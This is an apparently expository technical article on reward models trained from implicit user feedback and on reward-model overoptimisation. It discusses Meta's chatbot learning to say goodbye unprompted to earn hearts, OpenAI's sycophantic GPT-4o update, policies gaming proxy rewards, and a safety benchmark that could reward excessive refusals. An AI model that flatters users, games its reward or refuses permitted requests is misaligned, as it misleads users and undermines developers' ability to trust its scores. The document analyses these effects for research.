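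$$\hat m(X) + \frac{1}{\hat e(X)}\Big(Y - \hat e(X)\,\hat m(X)\Big) = \frac{Y}{\hat e(X)}.$$

The outcome model drops out completely, which leaves the ordinary weighted copies and their dependence on a propensity that the log can't identify.

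## How have the methods done in tests and on real user feedback?

When researchers simulate the missing copies, ImplicitRM recovers people's judgments better than competing methods. Related methods have done less well on real logs of clicks and ratings. Meta and OpenAI, which trained chatbots on users' reactions, describe no correction for missing feedback.

### ImplicitRM with simulated copies

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets:

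- HelpSteer has about 37,000 prompts with responses, which annotators rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4.
- UltraFeedback has responses to about 64,000 prompts, which the language model GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10.
- PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 dialogues, with labels for the severity of any harm from 0 to 3.

None of the datasets records which responses users actually copied. The researchers split each dataset's ratings at the median to get a yes-or-no approval, simulated which approved responses users copied, and trained small networks on top of a frozen language model. They then compared the predicted rewards with the true approvals on a test set. The table shows $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every response the average.

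| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (silence counts as disapproval) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best other baseline | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM beats the naive method by a large margin, but it beats the best other baseline by only 0.03 to 0.05. That baseline is a different method on each of the three datasets, and all three methods come from research on positive and unlabeled data or on noisy labels. One of them, SelectMix, had a lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM on both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

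The default frozen model was a reward model, so it had already learned something about human preferences. ImplicitRM doesn't seem to depend on this. With five ordinary language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, it raised $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF by 0.19 to 0.28 over the naive method.

Inverse weighting and the doubly robust method did poorly, but the comparison can't show how much harm came from variance or wrong propensities. Wang and colleagues adapted both methods to copying data by treating every uncopied response as disliked, so the labels were wrong before any weighting. If the weights depend only on the response, a flexible reward model will learn the copying rate instead of the approval rate, even when the weights are perfect. Three more elaborate propensity methods also treated uncopied responses as disliked, but they still beat the naive method on every dataset.

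### What the simulated users did

Wang and colleagues set the probability that a simulated user acts to

$$P(T=1 \mid Y^*) = 0.5^{\,1-Y^*}.$$

Satisfied users always act, and dissatisfied users act half the time. The researchers then hid copies of liked responses at random until only a chosen share $\alpha$ of those responses had a copy.

This conflicts with the proof, which assumes that among responses with the same features, whether a user acts doesn't depend on whether they approve. But the 0.5 doesn't change the log the reward model is trained on, because a dissatisfied user leaves no copy either way.

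The log therefore has the constant propensity discussed earlier, here $\alpha$, under which raw copying rates already rank responses correctly. The naive method's main error, given enough data, is that its scores are too low by the factor $\alpha$. How much does $R^2$ punish this? Suppose half of the responses are good, half are bad, and the text makes it obvious which is which. With unlimited data, the naive method gives bad responses 0 and good ones $\alpha$. Its mean squared error is $\frac12(1-\alpha)^2$ and the variance of the labels is $\frac14$, so

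$$R^2 = 1 - 2(1-\alpha)^2.$$

ImplicitRM's estimates can converge to any approval rate and propensity whose product is the copying rate. If both start at 0.5, the simplified updates from the earlier calculation make each equal to the square root of the copying rate, so good responses get the reward $\sqrt\alpha$.

| Share of liked responses with a copy | $R^2$, naive | $R^2$, even split | Difference |
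|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.62 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The even split uses the wrong propensity in every row and ranks responses no better than the naive method, but its $R^2$ is much higher when copies are rare. When Wang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in the same way on UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method fell from about 0.65 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to about 0.10 at $\alpha = 0.9$.

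The example shows that a large gain in $R^2$ can appear without a correct propensity or a better ranking. It doesn't prove that ImplicitRM merely took square roots, because real responses are less predictable than in the example and neural networks don't follow the simplified updates exactly. The researchers measured only $R^2$ and two kinds of average error. Counting how often the reward model scores a liked response above a disliked one would have been more informative.

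The experiments provide little evidence about Theorem 3.2, which states that the loss is unbiased if the four group probabilities are correct. The researchers evaluated only the final rewards, which can be good even when the loss is biased, as the example of votes with wrong weights showed, or bad when it is unbiased. Because the simulation supplied the true approvals and actions, they could have compared the estimated probabilities with the true ones, or averaged the loss over many simulated logs and compared it with the ideal loss. A harder simulation would also assign different propensities to factual answers and chat.

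### An ablation that should have changed nothing

Wang and colleagues also tested two versions of ImplicitRM, each with one part switched off, to see what that part contributes. One rules out liked but uncopied responses by setting $\phi^{\text{PP}}$ to zero and rescaling the other probabilities. The other freezes the propensity model.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
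| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| No liked but uncopied responses | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| Frozen propensity model | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| Full ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The researchers conclude that both parts matter, but there is a problem with the second row. ImplicitRM's label for a response is $\phi^{\text{PA}} + \phi^{\text{PP}}$. With $\phi^{\text{PP}} = 0$, the label is 1 for every copied response and 0 for every uncopied one, the same as in the naive method. The propensity model can't change the result, because it has its own network and no longer affects the labels. This version should therefore match the naive method, but its $R^2$ on UltraFeedback is three times as high.

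Something other than the formula must explain the difference. It could be the learning rate, the stopping rule or code that departs from the published description. Whatever it is, it accounts for more than half of ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method on every dataset. (The check marks in the published table fit the two versions the other way round. If the table is right and the text is wrong, the unexplained share is still at least 40%.)

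### Twenty steps of safety training

The researchers next used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B and Qwen3-Instruct-4B. They tested these policies on three collections of harmful requests, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judging whether each response was safe.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5, naive reward | Qwen2.5, ImplicitRM | Qwen3, naive reward | Qwen3, ImplicitRM |
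|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| StrongReject | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

On HarmBench, the first policy's share of unsafe responses fell from 16% to 7%. ImplicitRM also beat the three other methods in this test on every benchmark and with both policies.

In one respect this is better evidence than $R^2$. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in its usual form takes several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number therefore has no effect. If ImplicitRM had only corrected the scale of the naive rewards, the policies should have been about the same.

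However, the safety test's instructions tell the judge to count a refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every request would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues don't report how the policies handled harmless requests, so part of the improvement could come from refusing too much. They also don't give scores for the policies before training, so readers can't tell whether the naive reward made them safer or less safe.

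Training lasted 20 steps, with 256 prompts per step and four responses per prompt, or about 20,000 responses in total. That is too short to reveal overoptimisation, which appears only once a policy has moved far enough from where it started. A single measurement after 20 steps can't show whether safety would have kept rising, levelled off or fallen with more training. The researchers say they chose 20 steps partly to prevent overfitting, which is sensible when training a policy, but a bad reward model would do the most damage in a longer run.

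### CausalRM

Wang and colleagues report that CausalRM improved safety by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. They also tested it on the same three datasets as ImplicitRM, where its mean absolute errors were 0.27 on HelpSteer, 0.225 on UltraFeedback and 0.119 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Since these datasets contain ratings rather than user behaviour, the tests had to simulate the missing and mistaken feedback, as ImplicitRM's did.

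CausalRM's percentage gains are much larger than ImplicitRM's, but they depend on the baseline. Wang and colleagues' CausalRM scored 0.865 on WildGuardMix. If the 49.2% gain refers to that score, the baseline was about 0.58. ImplicitRM reached 0.88 on the first policy, a gain of only 15%, because its baseline was 0.77. Different policies or simulated logs could explain the gap between the baselines, so these numbers don't show which method is better.

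### Clicks at Baidu

Researchers can test the methods more realistically on search engines, where they have both real clicks and separate judgments of quality. The Chinese search company Baidu released a log of 1.2 billion search sessions, along with expert ratings of nearly 400,000 pairs of queries and documents. Lixin Zou and colleagues, who published the data, compared four methods that correct for a document's position on the page. Overall, none did significantly better than a model trained on uncorrected clicks.

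Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected that flaws in the original experiments were to blame. Ordering the documents at random scored higher than any of the published models. The inverse weights came from a software library instead of Baidu's own clicks, and about a fifth of the documents were placeholders. The researchers removed the placeholders, trained better models and estimated the effect of position from the clicks. Four methods gave similar estimates, all showing that users click much more on the top results.

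Position bias was therefore real, and the propensities were probably roughly correct. Yet the corrections improved rankings little or not at all when measured against the experts' judgments. When the models scored each document separately, inverse weighting did significantly worse than no correction with either set of language-model features. When the models compared documents on the same page, it gave a small but significant improvement with two of the three sets of features. The choice of features and of the basic loss mattered far more than the correction.

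One of the methods, RegressionEM, gives unclicked documents the same fractional labels that ImplicitRM gives uncopied responses, so its results on Baidu's log are the closest thing to a test of ImplicitRM's loss on real users. RegressionEM improved the ranking slightly, and only some of the improvements were statistically significant. However, its propensity depends only on position and is easier to identify than ImplicitRM's.

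Hager and colleagues also trained six language models from scratch, one for each loss. The ranking score adds up the expert ratings of the top ten documents, giving more weight to higher positions. Ranking the documents randomly gives a score of about 6.69.

| Training loss | Correction | Ranking score (higher is better) | Click prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document separately | None | 7.25 | 0.227 |
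| Each document separately | Two-tower model | 7.46 | 0.218 |
| Each document separately | Inverse weighting | 6.30 | 0.222 |
| Whole page | None | 8.48 | – |
| Whole page | Inverse weighting | 7.45 | – |
| Whole page | Dual learning algorithm | 7.80 | – |

In the third row, inverse weighting predicted clicks better than no correction but ranked documents worse than chance. A model with no correction ranked them best. In the earlier experiments, BM25, a simple formula that scores documents by matching words, beat every model trained on clicks.

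Hager and colleagues consider several explanations for why the corrections failed, without settling on one. Users and experts may want different things, in which case a corrected model could be right about users and still score badly on the experts' ratings. The experts also rated documents from the top 1,000 candidates, while users had seen only the top ten, and just 13% of the experts' queries appeared in the training log. In later simulations, they showed that misspecified models can pick up extra bias from how a search engine places documents. This might explain part of the failure, but they didn't test it on Baidu's data.

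Competitions on the same log haven't resolved the question. The winners of one in 2023 used a two-tower model but didn't compare it with an uncorrected version. The organisers of another found that the dual learning algorithm was only marginally better than an uncorrected loss that considers the whole page. All of this evidence comes from one search engine, but it suggests that a correction that works in simulation may not work on real clicks.

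### Star ratings at eBay

Feedback sometimes contains very little information about quality. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied ratings of machine-translated product titles on eBay. Users had given 148,000 ratings of one to five stars to about 69,000 Spanish titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings had essentially no correlation with the users' (−0.05). The experts also agreed poorly with each other, so part of the problem is that product titles are hard to rate. But users may have been rating something else, such as the product, its picture or their experience with the seller.

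The researchers then tried to use the ratings to improve a translation model. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine translation and a human one.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.4 |
| Learning from star ratings | 28.2 |
| Learning from randomly shuffled ratings | 28.2 |
| Doubly controlled learning from star ratings | 28.4 |
| Imitating all the logged translations | 34.5 |
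| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |

Real ratings did no better than random ones. The doubly controlled method, which combines logged ratings with a model's predictions much as doubly robust estimation does, didn't help either. It raised the reward model's estimate of user satisfaction, but only because that model greatly overrated translations with serious faults. Imitating the old system's translations helped a lot, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers chose those translations by star rating or at random.

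These methods corrected for which translations the old system showed, but not for which users left a rating, so the results don't test voting propensities. Even so, weighting by propensity would not fix ratings in which users judged the product, such as a pair of shoes, instead of the translation.

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with clicks. When a user searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the translation for containing the search words. After this training, 68% of the words counted as matches, compared with 63% after plain imitation. BLEU rose by only 0.1, although translations needed somewhat fewer edits to match the human versions. The clicks helped because the search terms indicated which words the user wanted, so the researchers didn't have to treat each click as general approval.

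### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained their reward model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot would get a heart, and it did this well. When they used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts, the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

They then trained policies on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and gave each policy at least a million prompts from real users.

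| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even a million prompts left a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from less than 1% to almost 19%.

The larger increase in hearts is clearly real, but both the reward model and the live test measured the chance that a user approves *and* reacts, so neither can show how much of the increase came from greater approval. The "bye" messages suggest that some of it did not come from approval. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the policies trained on hearts learned to say goodbye more and to ask about half as many follow-up questions. With the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes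 said goodbye several times in a row to a user who hadn't tried to leave.

If users like farewells no more than other messages but react to them twice as often, a propensity correction with the right values would cancel the farewells' advantage. But the log would look the same if users reacted to all messages equally often and liked farewells twice as much. Han and colleagues noticed the problem by reading conversations and limited it by putting less weight on hearts. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, which seems more practical than estimating the propensity from the log.

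### Thumbs up and down at OpenAI

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable responses, and users' stored memories can sometimes increase sycophancy, though OpenAI had no evidence that memories do so broadly.

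OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none was specifically for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

The account doesn't mention any correction for differences in which users vote, and it doesn't give enough detail to tell whether one would have helped. A correction might have helped if users who enjoyed being flattered were more likely to vote than users who found it irritating. But suppose 85% of users approve of a flattering answer and 75% approve of a candid one. A perfect correction would recover those numbers, and the policy would still learn to flatter. The early users' reaction makes this possibility hard to dismiss. OpenAI also couldn't use propensities to decide how much weight to give votes relative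 to its other reward signals, and it places much of the blame on that weighting.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Reweighting the votes can't show long-term satisfaction, because a thumbs up records only what a user thought at the time.

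## Why can a policy trained on an unbiased reward still be bad?

Suppose a developer has solved every problem described so far and has an unbiased estimate of the true reward of each response. This is more than the theorems guarantee, since they are about the training loss. The developer then trains a policy to write the responses with the highest estimates. Training favours responses whose estimates are high because the error happened to be positive, as well as those whose estimates are high because the response is good.

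### The optimiser's curse

Let $r_i$ be the true reward of response $i$ and $\hat r_i$ an unbiased estimate of it. Let $i^*$ be the best response and $\hat\imath$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb E[\hat r_{\hat\imath}] \;\ge\; \mathbb E[\hat r_{i^*}] \;=\; r_{i^*} \;\ge\; \mathbb E[r_{\hat\imath}].$$

The response with the highest estimate, the winner, has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best response. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best response's estimate equals its true reward on average, and no response has a higher true reward. So the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its own true reward, and it is strictly higher on average if noise ever puts another response ahead of the best one.

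*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where managers choose the project with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed. With three equally good options and estimates that have a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks when one option is clearly better, but more slowly than the paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changes the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

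Developers make this kind of choice in best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt and they keep the one with the highest reward model score. If 16 responses are equally good and the noise in their scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the 16 errors averages 1.77. Best-of-16 therefore appears to gain 1.77 points on average without improving the response. Scoring the chosen response again with new, independent judgments would reveal this, because the new estimate would be unbiased for that response.

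Real responses differ in quality. If true quality is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, and the winner's estimate is $1.77 \times \sqrt2 = 2.50$ points above average. How much of that is real? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula. When quality and noise are independent and normal, the real share of the gain is

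$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

which is one half here. The real gain is 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a developer who could see true quality.

Training with a KL penalty also divides the gain in estimated reward between quality and error. With a large supply of possible responses, the optimal policy raises the average estimate by the sum of the variances of quality and error, divided by $\beta$, but raises average quality by only the variance of quality divided by $\beta$. When rewards are noisy, the policy therefore improves less than the scores suggest, but it doesn't get worse unless something else goes wrong.

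### When some estimates are noisier than others

Now suppose 15 responses have a true value of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, while one has a true value of −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 2. All 16 estimates are unbiased. The highest estimate among the 15 is usually about 0.17, and the bad response's estimate exceeds that about 28% of the time. When it does, it averages about 1.4.

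Best-of-16 therefore has an average true value of −0.28, compared with −0.06 for picking a response at random. More candidates make this worse. With 160 candidates in the same proportions, best-of-160 picks one of the ten bad responses about 95% of the time.

Propensity weights create this kind of uneven noise because they are largest for the responses that users rarely rate. In the earlier log of 1,000 responses with a 2% voting rate, the weighted estimate of the approval rate had a standard deviation of 0.16. If users had voted on half of the responses, it would have been 0.027. A developer who compares the two kinds of response by their weighted estimates will too often pick the kind that users seldom rate. A reward model averages out some of the noise by pooling votes on similar responses, but it still has less information about the kinds with few votes.

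*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example with an unlimited supply of responses, whose true quality has a standard normal distribution. The score equals true quality, except that responses with quality between −1 and 1 also get unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 2. Almost all of the highest scores belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

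Kwa and colleagues state that as the developer raises the score required for selection, the average true quality of the selected responses approaches 0, the same as with no selection. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1 instead, because among the mediocre responses, the better ones need less noise to reach a high score. With either limit, average quality stays bounded while scores rise indefinitely. If the noise affected only responses with a quality between −2 and −1, the limit would be −1, which is worse than picking at random.

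### A tiny average error and a terrible policy

Even without noise, a reward model that is almost perfect on average can lead to a bad policy if its few errors are on the responses that most affect what the policy learns.

Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses are worth 0.9 and nearly all the rest are worth 0.5. One in 10,000 is worth 0, perhaps because it flatters the user and ignores the question, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. All other scores are correct. The mean squared error is 0.0001, and $R^2$ is 0.993. A test set of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad responses, in which case the reward model makes no errors on it.

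The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales. For $\beta = 0.05$, the relative weights of the three types are

$$0.1\,e^{18}, \qquad 0.8999\,e^{10}, \qquad 0.0001\,e^{20}.$$

The bad type's extra 0.1 points multiply its odds against the good type by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which isn't enough to overcome its rarity. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same 0.1 points multiply the odds by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$.

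| $\beta$ | Share of bad responses | Average score | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 2.3 |
| 0.02 | 13% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 1.00 | 0.04 | 8.7 |

Weakening the penalty first improves the policy and then ruins it. The average score rises the whole time, so a developer who watches only the score would think the policy keeps improving. Best-of-$n$ has the same problem. The best of 100 responses has an average true reward of 0.89, but the best of 10,000 has only 0.33, because 63% of batches of 10,000 contain a bad response, which is always selected.

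*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example. The reward correlates positively with true quality among the original policy's responses, but it is highest for a poor response that this policy wrote 2% of the time.

The average error is small because the average is over the reference policy's responses. On the responses of the policy trained with $\beta = 0.01$, the mean squared error is 0.96, nearly 10,000 times as large. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of error "decision-dependent" because training the policy changes which responses the reward model scores.

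Could a cleverer way of using the scores avoid the problem? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method can always do so. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error under the reference policy, then for any method there is some true reward and some reward model with that error for which the method loses at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

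compared with a better policy. Here $C$ is the better policy's mean importance weight, which measures how rarely the reference policy wrote its responses. For a policy whose responses the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times, $C$ is 10,000. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, the guaranteed loss is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

More data would help a flexible reward model, since the log would eventually contain enough of the bad responses to correct their scores. It may not help a misspecified model, which can reduce its errors on some responses only by increasing them on others. Ackermann and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons.

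### Measuring overoptimisation

Finding where true quality starts to fall requires knowing the true quality of many responses. Human judgments are too expensive for this, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

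As a policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta'$ how soon they turn into losses. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta'$, so halving $\beta'$ doubles the best possible gain. For best-of-$n$, the divergence follows from $n$ alone:

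$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

The comparisons had none of the faults that unbiased methods correct. Every pair got a label, and the label always favoured the response with the higher gold reward. The policies still overoptimised, and perfect propensities would not have prevented it.

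Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall either, since it only makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy may then write answers far longer than anyone wants.

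Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped more than going over the same data four times, which made no improvement. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

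The KL penalty let policies reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold reward, so its effect was like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. The experiment also used a gold model in place of human preferences, so it left out any gap between the labels and what people want.

### What later studies found

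Huang and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ on GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset where checking answers for correctness can replace a gold model. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in ordinary RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished responses, and across model sizes.

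Collecting new judgments as the policy changes reduces the problem. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter gold model compared the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new proxy and a new policy. The proxies became more accurate and overoptimisation shrank, especially when each proxy learned from all the comparisons collected so far. But for most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

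Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the proxies, so the number of useful rounds may not carry over to larger models. But Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that each additional round helps less. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta' d \log k$ to the gold reward, so the second round adds more than either the third or the fourth.

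Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the result depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit a given prompt. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the reference policy, the gain in true reward satisfies

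$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from the divergence and the second from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average suit the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the maximum of many normal values rises very slowly with their number. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit.

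When $pM$ is 1,000, the data limit is $3.9\sigma$, and a policy needs at least 7.6 nats to reach it. Moving further doesn't raise the limit, and a thousand times as many comparisons would raise it to only $5.4\sigma$. The model assumes that rewards are independent, so judging one response gives no information about similar ones. This leaves out most of what a reward model does. Only the fraction $p$ represents generalisation between prompts.

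The formula nevertheless fits their experiments well. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers found the peak gold reward over best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 responses, then tested how the peak depends on $M$. For the smallest proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. The advantage over $\log M$ was statistically significant with larger proxies and noise-free labels. The trend persisted when noise changed a third of the labels.

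Additional data therefore seem to help less and less, and even this result is a little optimistic. The researchers found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have. They also selected or reweighted finished responses instead of training a policy.

### Errors with heavy tails

Does a KL penalty guarantee a limit on the damage? Kwa and colleagues show that the answer depends on how likely very large errors are. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

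$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

Suppose that under the reference policy, the error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$. Responses with errors above 10,000 then appear once in a trillion times. A new policy could write them once in a thousand times and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average score by about 10 points or more, and the divergence is only about

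$$0.001 \times \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

If the errors exceed a million, the policy gains the same 10 points when only one in 100,000 responses has such an error, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. True quality hardly changes in either case, because at least 99.9% of responses are the same as before.

If the error instead exceeded $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, the first of these changes would take about 10 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 points would take at least 50 nats for any policy.

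Kwa and colleagues prove the general result. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target average reward, however high, and any divergence from the reference policy, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, any gain in its average over the reference policy's shrinks to zero as the divergence does. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

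The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case true quality might still improve. They expect worse results when developers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed value, as some do.

The penalty does work under two conditions: the errors are light-tailed, and they are independent of true quality. The reason is visible in the formula for the optimal policy,

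$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(V+X)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{V/\beta}\; e^{X/\beta}.$$

If true quality $V$ and error $X$ are independent under the reference policy, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ doesn't affect the distribution of $V$. As long as the averages of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$ are finite, the policy's true quality is the same as it would have been with the true reward and the same $\beta$. If true quality has no upper limit, the policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. However, the error makes the policy move further from the reference policy for the same improvement. When quality and error are normal with equal variances, the KL divergence from the reference policy is twice as large. With a heavy-tailed error, the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so no penalty strength gives an optimal policy.

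Nobody can observe a reward model's errors directly, so Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, one reward model's scores looked roughly normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were less clear but still consistent with light tails. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have moved 13 nats from the original policy to gain about 0.02 points, which is a very poor exploit. These tests can't rule out rare large errors, since 16,000 samples would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million responses.

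A developer can rule out heavy tails by using a bounded reward, such as a probability of approval. But the reward model that gave a perfect score to one worthless response in 10,000 was bounded too. It failed the other condition, that errors be independent of true quality, because its errors all fell on the worst responses. Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice probably depend on true quality, and that this dependence explains the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured.

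## Which guarantees matter for the policy, and how can they be had?

A developer needs a limit on regret, the true reward lost by using the learned policy instead of the best available one. Regret is large only if the reward model underrates the best policy or overrates the policy that training picks. An unbiased loss limits neither error. A developer can limit the damage from overrating by training cautiously, and can measure the overrating by asking people to judge the new policy's responses.

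### Two errors that add up to regret

Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $\hat V(\pi)$ its average score from the reward model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest average score. Adding and subtracting the scores gives

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

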